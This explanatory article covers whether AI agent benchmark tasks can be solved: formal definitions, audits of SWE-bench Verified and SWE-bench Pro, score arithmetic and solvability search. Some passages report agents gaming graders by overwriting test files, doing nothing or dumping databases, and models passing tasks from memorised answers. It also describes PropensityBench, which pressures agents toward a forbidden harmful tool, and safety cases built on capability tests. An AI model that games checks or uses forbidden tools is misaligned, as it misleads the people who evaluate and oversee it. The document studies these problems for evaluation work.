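# Guaranteeing that AI benchmark tasks can be solved

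## What does it mean for a benchmark task to be solvable?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions such as running commands, clicking through websites, editing files or writing to people. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark is interactive when the agent's behaviour partly determines what it encounters next. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, regardless of the number of turns. A short task with a single tool call may count as interactive if the result of the call changes what follows, but a long dialogue does not count if the designer wrote the later prompts in advance.

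When an agent fails a benchmark task, it may lack the ability, or the task may have been impossible to pass. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of tasks that agents carry out on a command line, lists several reasons a task might have no passes. The agents may lack a capability, the instruction may leave out something essential, the task author's own solution may be broken, the environment may be unreliable, or the grading program may accept the wrong behaviour. The score is zero in every case. Designers therefore try to guarantee that a solution exists, but "solvable" can mean at least four different things.

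### The parts of a task

A task instance is one concrete, runnable version of a task. Suppose the agent's instruction is to buy the cheapest direct train ticket from Leeds to London for Friday morning and save it as a PDF. Any part of the task can make this impossible.

The instruction may leave something out. It is usually the only specification the agent sees, as in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of command-line jobs that take minutes to hours. If the grader looks for the PDF in a folder called "tickets" and the instruction never mentions the folder, a correct purchase fails. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench found this defect in tasks that asked for a script without giving a file path, while the tests assumed a particular one.

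The environment is the software the agent acts in, here a booking site and a file system. If an earlier run bought the last seat and nobody reset the site, there is no ticket left to buy. The tools may also be inadequate. For example, the agent might be able to search for trains and fill in forms but not pay. The budget is the limit on actions, time, tokens or money. If the booking form alone takes 34 actions, the agent cannot succeed with a budget of 30.

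The remaining parts are the grader, which decides whether a run counts as a success, and the reference solution, which the task's author writes or records to check that the grader accepts it. Suppose two trains tie for the lowest fare and the grader passes only the earlier one. An agent that books the later train has followed the instruction but fails. Errors in the reference solution can also spread into the grader. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of final-state grading, in which the grader compares the environment at the end of a run with the state produced by the task author's sequence of tool calls. If fares have changed since the author recorded that sequence, the grader accepts only a train that is no longer the cheapest.

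Benchmarks package these parts differently. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task as an instruction, a container that holds the environment, a test suite and a reference solution. *SkillsBench* (2026) has the same four components and accepts a task only once the reference solution passes every check. The harness is the software that connects the model to the task. It turns the model's text into actions and sets the model's tools and limits, so every score reflects the model and harness together.

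### A formal definition

The standard model for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for AI researchers, drawing on operations research, and benchmark designers still use it: *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) models tasks on company databases this way. A pass-or-fail task needs two changes to the model. A set of accepted end states replaces the numerical reward, and a budget caps the run. In the simplest case, where nothing is random, a task instance then consists of:

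- *S*, a set of states, each a complete description of the environment at one moment, with a starting state *s*₀;
- *A*, the actions that the tools allow, one of which ends the run;
- *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*, the transition function, which gives the state that follows each action;
- *Ω*, the possible observations, and *O*: *S* × *A* → *Ω*, which gives what the agent sees after each action;
- *G*, the goal states, in which the errand is really done, and *F*, the accepted end states, which the grader passes;
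- *B*, the budget, counted here in actions.

Recent benchmarks define their tasks in similar terms. *OmniStepBench* (2026) lists an instruction, a starting workspace, a tool set, a specification of the files to produce, a scorer and a time limit. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which covers transactions with blockchain tokens, adds conditions on the whole run, such as requiring that certain assets never move. These conditions fit the definition above if each state includes a log of the agent's actions so far.

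The agent has a history (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ) of observations and actions, where *o*₀ contains the instruction, but it does not see the state. A policy *π* assigns an action to every history. Many worlds may fit the same *o*₀, and *W* is the set of them. The worlds in *W* share the instruction, the tools and the budget, but may differ in the starting state, how the environment responds, or what the grader accepts.

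Four claims about a task now come apart, each stronger than the one before:

1. The goal is reachable. Some sequence of actions leads from *s*₀ to a state in *G*.
2. The grader accepts the result. Some sequence of actions leads from *s*₀ to a state that lies in both *G* and *F*.
3. One policy works in every world. There is a *π*, which depends on the history alone, such that following *π* in any world of *W* ends in a state that lies in both *G* and *F* for that world.
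4. That policy works within the budget. It needs at most *B* actions in every world of *W*.

In the strict sense, a task is solvable only when the last claim holds. The train errand can fail at any level. Without a means of paying, the agent cannot reach the goal. If the grader uses an outdated fare, the agent can reach the goal but no correct purchase passes. The unnamed folder is a subtler defect, because the agent can pass by saving the PDF in "tickets", but no policy would also pass if the grader checked "downloads" instead, which is equally consistent with the instruction. The form with 34 fields makes only the claim about the budget false.

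The third claim has a long history in automated planning. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, define a plan as a tree that branches on what the agent observes, and count it as a solution only if it reaches the goal from every starting state the problem description allows. In their running example, an agent must cross a four-by-four grid from one corner to the opposite corner. There is a monster in one of the two squares next to the goal and another in one of a second pair of squares, which makes four possible worlds. The agent may step only onto safe squares, so no fixed route works in all four. But the agent can smell each monster's stench from adjacent squares, so a plan succeeds in all four worlds if it has the agent check for the stench in a few places and then choose its route based on what it smells.

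### Two doors

The gap between the second claim and the third is the one that designers most easily overlook. A small example isolates it.

A prize lies behind one of two doors. The agent can open either door, but opening the wrong one ends the task. Nothing in the instruction or the first observation indicates which door has the prize, so *W* contains two worlds, one with the prize on the left and one with it on the right. Each world has a winning action. The grader always judges correctly whether the agent holds the prize.

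Any policy's first choice depends only on *o*₀, which is identical in the two worlds. A deterministic policy therefore opens the same door in both and loses in one of them. A randomized policy that opens the left door with probability *p* wins with probability *p* in one world and 1 − *p* in the other, so in at least one world its chance of winning is no more than one half. A larger budget doesn't help, because a wrong choice ends the run.

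Learning theorists call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the version presented in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. The paper's solution is to let the agent consult a mentor. Logicians who study games apply the general principle that a player with imperfect information cannot follow a strategy that makes different moves in situations she cannot tell apart (*Uniform Strategies*, 2012). *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) distinguishes between knowing that some winning strategy exists and knowing that a particular strategy will win. The agent at the doors knows only that a winning strategy exists.

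In the two-door task, the task author knows where the prize is, so the reference solution "open left" will pass the grader on every replay. This shows that the goal is reachable and that the grader accepts the result, but it doesn't make the task any fairer. Anthropic's guide says that a reference solution proves a task solvable, which is right if "solvable" means the second claim. The same passage also asks that everything the grader checks be clear from the task description, and the two-door task violates this requirement. Keren and colleagues note that running the task author's tool sequence does not ensure that the task is solvable or that the instruction holds enough information. They therefore have a separate agent attempt each task with partial hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details blanked out. Success with these hints is better evidence than a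 replay, but it still doesn't establish the third claim, because the agents under test get no hints.

Small changes to the example move it up the scale. If a wrong door merely closes again, the policy "try left, then right" wins in both worlds and needs a budget of two actions. If the agent can look through a window before choosing, two actions again suffice, but a budget of one would make the task unsolvable even though a winning policy exists. Unreliable clues are harder to handle. In the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, one door hides a tiger and the other a reward. The agent may listen before it opens either door, but listening points to the wrong door 15% of the time. Their long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. By Bayes' rule, the agent is then about 97% sure. No finite amount of listening can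 make it certain, so a designer of such a task can promise only a high probability of success.

Wang and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the agent gets the same instruction but must act differently depending on a fact it can check. In one pair, the user asks the agent to transfer a token to Bob but keep the 50 dollars' worth of currency in an account attached to the token. If the account is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money before transferring the token. If it is locked, the agent should stop, because the transfer would also give Bob the money. The pair is fair because the agent can query the lock. The designers also required each task's reference run to fail on the other task, so that no agent can pass both by replaying one of those runs. The best of 15 models got both tasks right in 42 of 45 such pairs, and the weakest did so in one.

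All of this depends on which worlds belong in *W*, which the mathematics does not determine, so designers have to use judgement. If *W* contains only the actual world, the third claim reduces to the second, because a policy can replay the known answer. If *W* contains every logically possible world, including those in which the booking site shows false fares, hardly any task is solvable. Designers choose a set in between, made up of the worlds that a competent reader of the instruction would take seriously, and they usually defend their choice by inspecting the tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did so in its *Research Update* (2025), which tested an agent on real changes to open-source software. Its researchers reviewed all the tasks by hand and judged that none needed private knowledge, partly because the projects conduct all their discussion in public. That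 is a reasonable argument for the third claim, but unlike a replay, it cannot be checked by running a program.

### Validity in both directions

The most widely cited terms come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote after finding flaws in several popular benchmarks (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025). Task validity means that a task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". Outcome validity means that the evaluation result correctly indicates whether the agent succeeded. In the notation above, outcome validity requires *F* and *G* to coincide, at least on the states that agents can reach.

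A task is valid if agents succeed at it if and only if they have the capability it is meant to test. An impossible task violates the "if" condition by producing false failures, since even capable agents fail it. Shortcuts violate the "only if" condition because they let agents without the capability pass, which produces false successes. Guaranteeing that a task is solvable helps only with the "if" condition and does not ensure it, since the solution may require an unrelated skill. For example, a train-booking task with a hard visual puzzle at the checkout is solvable, but an agent that is excellent at booking trains may still fail it.

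Showing that a task is solvable does not help establish the "only if" half, that an agent passes only if it has the ability being tested. ALFWorld is a benchmark of household errands in text form, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple patrol routine that visits likely places in a fixed order and solves every game in the benchmark's unseen set, in 9.7 steps on average. Another patrol routine ignores the observations, reads only the list of available actions, and also solves every unseen game. Adding decoy actions to that list reduced the second routine's success rate to 18.7%. The two routines demonstrate that the games are solvable, but they are also evidence that passing them takes very little of the ability the benchmark seems to test.

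The Checklist's recommendations divide in the same way. Stating software versions, managing the rate limits of web services and running an automatic solver that carries out the reference solution all guard against impossible tasks. Keeping the correct answers out of the agent's reach guards against shortcuts. Later designers have not always distinguished between the two problems. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific visualisation, adopts both of the Checklist's definitions and bases its case for task validity on a taxonomy that links each task to the capability it is meant to test. This link helps explain what success on a task would mean, but it doesn't show that the task can be solved, since an impossible task could have the same label.

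### What a guarantee assumes

Proofs and tests of solvability rest on assumptions about the task, and five of them matter most in practice:

- The environment is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result and a solution that worked once will work again.
- Somebody, or some search program, knows a working path from the starting state to a result that the grader accepts.
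- The agent can control the inputs that would reveal a hidden rule, and need not wait for the environment to supply them by chance.
- The candidate family, meaning the set of hidden rules or values that might be true, has known limits, so that the agent's observations can narrow it down far enough to act.
- The budget covers the exploration that an agent needs to find out what to do, as well as the steps of a solution that its author already knew.

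## How much do broken tasks distort scores?

A task that no agent can pass adds one failure to every agent's record. This does little harm while agents fail most tasks. As agents improve, impossible tasks make up a growing share of their failures, until a failure is more likely to be caused by a broken task than by a weakness in the agent.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that a share *u* of a benchmark's tasks cannot be passed, and that an agent solves a share *p* of the rest. The agent's score is

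*s* = (1 − *u*)*p*.

It fails all the impossible tasks, which are a share *u* of the benchmark, and it fails another (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) through its own shortcomings. The share of its failures that the tasks cause is therefore

*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)).

The denominator is the agent's total failure rate, so the expression equals *u*/(1 − *s*). If 10% of tasks are impossible, those impossible tasks cause 18% of the failures of an agent that solves 50% of the sound tasks, 53% for one that solves 90%, and 92% for one that solves 99%. The table gives this share for other values of *u*.

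| Impossible tasks (*u*) | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% | *p* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 16% | 28% | 66% | 95% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 98% |

If a fraction *u* of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, those tasks cause half of the failures once the score reaches 1 − 2*u*. For example, if 10% of tasks are impossible, that score is 80%.

Impossible tasks don't change how agents rank, because they lower every agent's score by the same factor, but they do distort comparisons of error rates. An agent that solves 99% of sound tasks fails them a tenth as often as an agent that solves 90%. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, the two agents' overall failure rates are 10.9% and 19%, so the better agent appears to fail more than half as often as the other.

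All of this assumes that nobody passes a broken task and that the grader judges every other task correctly, but neither is true in practice.

### The first clean-up of SWE-bench

Much of the evidence about the size of *u* comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of software repairs, and its two successors. Each task starts from an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and it must edit the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the developers' repair. The second set checks that the edit has not broken anything else.

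The developers' fix serves as the reference solution, so every task has at least one solution that the grader accepts, as long as the environment is set up properly. When a task is defective, it is usually because an agent could not work out from the issue and the code what the hidden tests require.

In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the AI company OpenAI reported that it hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks so it could remove the broken ones. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all.

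In one rejected task, the issue describes a function in the scikit-learn library that ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a specific warning that the setting is deprecated. The developers had chosen the exact wording of that warning in a discussion that the agent could not see.

OpenAI kept 500 of the surviving tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks, so OpenAI also compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores also rose within individual difficulty levels, most clearly in the two easiest, which fits the removal of impossible tasks better than the removal of hard ones.

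The arithmetic above gives a rough check on the 68.3%. If every discarded task had been impossible and GPT-4o had solved 33.2% of the others, it would have scored about 10.5% on the original benchmark. It scored 16%, which implies that it passed roughly 8% of the discarded tasks. This estimate is crude because the 500 tasks are not a random sample of those that passed the filter, but it agrees with OpenAI's view that the filter was "likely to be overzealous". The 68.3% includes every task that at least one of three reviewers found doubtful, and fewer tasks than that were impossible.

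### The second audit

The clean-up left many defects in place. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem an engineer reported.

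In an audit of 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first fault. The issue asks for a diagram-drawing program to read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, though the issue never mentions it. An agent can make the program read type hints correctly and still fail, because the tests crash before they check its work.

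The second fault appears in a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The developers had fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic and submitted the fixes together. The task's description covers only one problem, that the function misses the root zero, but the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem described and then failed the tests for the other two.

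The audit does not support applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 tasks, which would give 297 broken ones. OpenAI picked the audited tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure, so broken tasks are overrepresented in the sample. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, which would be difficult if their graders rejected most correct answers.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, or 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 have faults. Tests that accept wrong answers, for example, would be most common among the tasks that models pass easily, which OpenAI did not audit.

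Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, had previously estimated the error rate at 5–10%. Its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still gives that estimate but is now labelled "Flawed". OpenAI's minimum deserves more weight because it comes from a one-by-one review of the tasks most likely to be broken.

Epoch AI also excludes 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its own computers, for example because their tests need network access or software versions conflict. Agents had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in a different set-up, so those 11 can be solved and the problem was the environment. Epoch AI calculates that the exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. Other organisations have excluded different numbers of tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, so published scores on the same benchmark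 do not always cover the same tasks.

### SWE-bench Pro

After the second audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks also come from the history of real software projects but are longer and more realistic. In July 2026 it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

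The audit began with an automated filter that examined each task's instructions and tests, and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the code and the environment investigated each task several times by running tests, inspecting files and studying how models had failed. A researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

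Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages can be read as shares of the whole public set, because the filter was not restricted to tasks that one model had failed. However, neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the count leaves out any faults the filter missed. OpenAI also reports no control group of unflagged tasks, which would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken.

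OpenAI sorted the faults into four main categories:

- Overly strict tests demand implementation details that the instructions do not specify, and so reject many correct solutions.
- Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
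- Low-coverage tests do not check the requested feature thoroughly, so an incomplete solution can pass.

The first three penalise agents that do good work, as did the missing file paths in Terminal-Bench. Low-coverage tests instead let faulty solutions pass. The two reviews disagreed most about this last category, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent review in 4.1%. Without it, the total is about 25% for the engineers and 23% for the agents. The estimate that roughly a quarter of the tasks are unfair to correct solutions is therefore better supported than the headline figure of 30%, which depends on how strictly a reviewer judges lenient tests.

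### How agents pass broken tasks

The best models' pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but only about 512 are sound, so it must have passed at least about 75 broken ones.

Lenient tests explain part of this, because a model can pass a task with low-coverage tests by solving half of the problem. But there are too few of these tasks to explain the whole excess. A model that passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests would score 76.7% by the agent review's count and 75.4% by the engineers' count. To reach 80.3%, a model also has to pass about 26 to 36 tasks whose tests or instructions can make correct work fail.

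One way to pass a broken task is to correctly guess what its instructions leave out. A programmer who knows a project's conventions may choose the same function name as its developers. OpenAI had its reviewing agents study the surrounding code because that code often supplies the missing details.

A model can also pass a broken task by remembering the answer from its training data. Developers train language models on large amounts of public code, which may include the repairs that SWE-bench uses as reference solutions. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter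 of that name around version 4.1, and decided to add it.

To find out how widespread such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the set over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training, but it doesn't show how many of their passes depended on it, and OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised. For scale, 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

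Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the scores on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI ran the same procedure on that benchmark and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

A "broken" task is therefore not always an unsolvable one, and the formula for the score needs another term. Let *b* be the share of broken tasks and *q* the share of them that the agent passes, by whatever means. Then

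*s* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*.

An outsider usually knows *s* and may have an estimate of *b*, but does not know *q*. For SWE-bench Pro, with *s* at 80.3% and *b* at 30%, the model could have solved anywhere from 72% of the sound tasks, if it passed all the broken ones, to 100%, if it passed about a third of the broken ones.

The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified, with a score of 80.9% and 82 broken tasks, gives a range of 77% to 97% on the other 418. If a model with this score passed 31 of the broken tasks, it would have solved 89% of the others, and the broken tasks would still cause a little over half of its failures.

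Rankings become unreliable when *q* differs between agents. If two models are equally good at repairing software, but one has memorised the answers to 31 unfair tasks and the other none, the first will score six points higher. This is why OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

### Errors in both directions

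Broken tasks also affect benchmarks outside software repair. Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks, in areas such as web browsing, cybersecurity and customer service. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how their designers reported results, and in eight cases the designers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation. The researchers then measured how many percentage points several newly found faults changed scores by.

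| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Serve customers under a company's rules | An agent that does nothing passes every request that it should refuse | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete freelance programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench | Write fast programs for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
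| WebArena | Carry out tasks on websites | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Operate a desktop computer | Websites have changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing outscored one built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. Beyond the tasks that can be passed by doing nothing, 2% require only that certain text appear somewhere in the reply, so an agent can pass them by printing the entire database. Combining the two methods gives a score of 40%.

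The figure for OSWorld looks like an upper limit. The score formula implies that impossible tasks lower an agent's score by *u* × *p*, and here *u* is 13 out of 46, or 28%. An agent would lose the full 28 points only if it could have passed all 13 tasks had they worked.

Four of the five benchmarks in the table gave scores that were too high, but this does not show that such errors are more common, because a grader that is too lenient is easier to expose than one that is too strict. A single empty reply that passes is enough to expose a lenient grader. To expose a strict one, somebody has to produce a correct solution, see it fail and argue that it was correct. OpenAI needed several engineers per task to do this. Both kinds of error can occur in the same benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, agents passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair, according to earlier research cited by Zhu and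 colleagues, and OpenAI found at least 82 flawed tasks, most of which reject correct repairs.

Because the two errors partly cancel, a plausible overall score is no evidence that a benchmark works. Correcting only one of them can also make the score less accurate. If a benchmark's designers tighten the lenient tests but leave the unfair ones alone, scores will fall, and they may end up further below the agents' real ability than they were above it before.

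Zhu and colleagues also used the Checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack websites that have known security holes. One type of attack makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP. The grader looked for that word in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This fault alone had raised scores by 32.5 points. They found a second fault because agents succeeded suspiciously often at another type of attack. The agents could contact the target server directly, without going through the website they were supposed to attack. Blocking direct contact lowered success rates by 10%.

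### When safety depends on failure

When a score is too low, someone choosing a programming assistant may at worst pass over a good one. The error is more serious when a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. The developer claims that causing a certain kind of harm would take certain abilities, that a model with those abilities would pass certain tests, and that this model fails them. A broken task undermines the second claim, because even a model with the abilities would fail it.

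Impossible tasks lower a model's score, which is unsafe when a high score is meant to trigger safeguards. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards once a model can solve 60% of a set of research problems. If 30% of the problems are impossible and the model can solve 80% of the rest, it scores 56% and the company doesn't add the safeguards. A cautious evaluator would count every problem known to be broken as one the model might have solved, which raises the possible score to 86%.

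OpenAI gave a safety reason for its first clean-up of SWE-bench. It was using the benchmark as one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomous action under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. If the benchmark underestimated a model, OpenAI could have recognised that level of risk too late.

Safety assessments in 2026 still rely heavily on claims about what models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, begins with the claim that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

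Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the models turned out to be more capable than the tests indicated, METR would lose its main reason for agreeing. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not recheck the tests behind the claim.

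METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more non-public information, covers the risk that AI systems speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When a model is near a threshold, even a modest share of broken tasks could change which side it appears to be on.

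METR and Anthropic both used several kinds of evidence, and neither relied on a SWE-bench score, so none of this means that broken tasks misled them. But few suitable tests are available. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. Based on all its evidence, METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

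METR also observed that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. This may well be a real weakness, but unclear instructions would produce the same kind of failure, so an evaluator has to read both the task and the agent's answer to tell which it is. METR wrote that setting a limit by testing alone would require it to develop more tasks that were both hard and ready for use. If no model has passed a task yet, evidence that it can be passed has to come from something other than models' scores.

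## How can a search prove that a task has a solution?

If a designer writes down exactly what each tool needs and returns, a program can work out whether the tools lead to the goal, without an agent having to pass the task first. The result is a solvability certificate, evidence of a solution that anyone can check. Its value depends on how much of the task the description covers, which differs widely between two recent benchmarks.

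### Forward chaining

The simplest search of this kind is forward chaining. The program starts with a list of what the agent already knows. It runs every tool whose inputs are all on the list, adds what those tools return, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. If the list then contains everything the goal requires, the task has a solution.

Suppose an agent has to send a patient a replacement inhaler. It knows the patient's number and has four tools:

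- `find_order` takes a patient number and returns an order number.
- `get_invoice` takes an order number and returns an invoice.
- `find_stock` takes an order number and returns the code of the warehouse that has the inhaler.
- `ship` takes an order number and a warehouse code and returns a delivery confirmation, which is the goal.

In round one, only `find_order` can run, and it adds the order number. In round two, `get_invoice` and `find_stock` can both run, and they add the invoice and the warehouse code. In round three, `ship` has both of its inputs and adds the confirmation. If the program records which tool added each item, it can trace back from the confirmation and leave out the invoice, which no other step needed. The remaining route is `find_order`, `find_stock`, `ship`.

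Now suppose that `find_stock` also requires an approval code, which only `ship` returns. Each tool still looks reasonable, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time could easily miss the problem. Forward chaining finds it in three rounds. The first round adds the order number, the second adds the invoice, and the third adds nothing. `find_stock` cannot run without the approval code from `ship`, and `ship` cannot run without the warehouse code, which only `find_stock` returns.

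If the search stops before reaching the goal, the task has no solution unless the agent can guess an input that no tool gives it. Suppose a sequence of calls did produce the warehouse code without guessing. The first call in that sequence to return something missing from the search's final list would have used only inputs on the list. The search would therefore have made the same call and added the result to its list, which contradicts the result being missing.

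The program has to check that all of a tool's inputs are available. If it drew an arrow from each input to each output and looked for a path, it would find one from the order number to the warehouse code and wrongly accept the broken task.

Forward chaining is fast because it never has to compare different orders of calls. An agent could call 20 tools once each in more than two quintillion orders, but forward chaining needs at most 210 checks. In the slowest case, each round makes only one more tool usable, so the first round takes 20 checks, the second takes 19 and so on.

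*PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark for planning with large collections of tools, counts a task as solvable if some valid sequence of tools leads from the types of data the agent starts with to the types it has to obtain. It excludes tasks whose shortest solution has fewer than five steps. If a task is supposed to need several starting inputs, the search must also prove that the target can't be reached from any smaller subset of them, which rules out tasks with unnecessary inputs.

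Because the list contains what the agent knows, forward chaining can catch some defects that a replay of the author's solution misses. In the two-door task, for example, a designer could describe the final tool as taking the prize's location as an input. No other tool returns that location, so the search would reject the task. This works only if the designer lists all the information that a correct choice depends on.

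### What PropensityBench guarantees

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) used a search of this kind in *PropensityBench*, a safety benchmark that measures how often an agent uses a harmful tool that its instructions forbid. They run each of its 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure, such as approaching deadlines or financial losses. In one scenario, an agent working as a cryptography specialist has to complete a security audit. It can use a harmless tool that carries out the audit, or a forbidden one that forcibly clears the warnings.

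A test like this needs a harmless route that works. If an agent cannot find the inputs for the harmless tool, it may use the harmful one because nothing else is available, and its choice is then weak evidence of its inclinations. Sehwag and colleagues therefore designed each pair of tools to achieve the same outcome at very different levels of risk, to separate what an agent tends to do from what it is able to do.

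A language model writes each scenario, including two lists of named values that describe the environment. The agent sees the known values at the start and has to discover the unknown ones. Each list has at least five entries, and no name appears in both. The scenario also has four to six "getter" tools, which return unknown values when the agent supplies the right inputs. The harmless tool takes its inputs from these lists. The harmful tool takes no inputs, so the agent can call it from the first turn.

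Every getter's inputs and outputs must come from the two lists. A getter does little more than compare its inputs with the stored values and return other values, so its written description captures nearly everything it does. Before accepting a scenario, a program treats the getters as links in a graph and checks that some sequence of calls provides every input the harmless tool needs. If none does, the language model must rewrite the tools and values. Sehwag and colleagues call this a "Deterministic Solvability Guarantee" and write that it "formally guarantees that the intended solution path is always achievable".

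In the simulation, however, the harmless tool never works. Any valid call to it returns one of the scenario's five error messages at random. The agent also learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in its own call. The researchers designed it this way to see whether the agent would persist with the harmless tool or switch to the harmful one.

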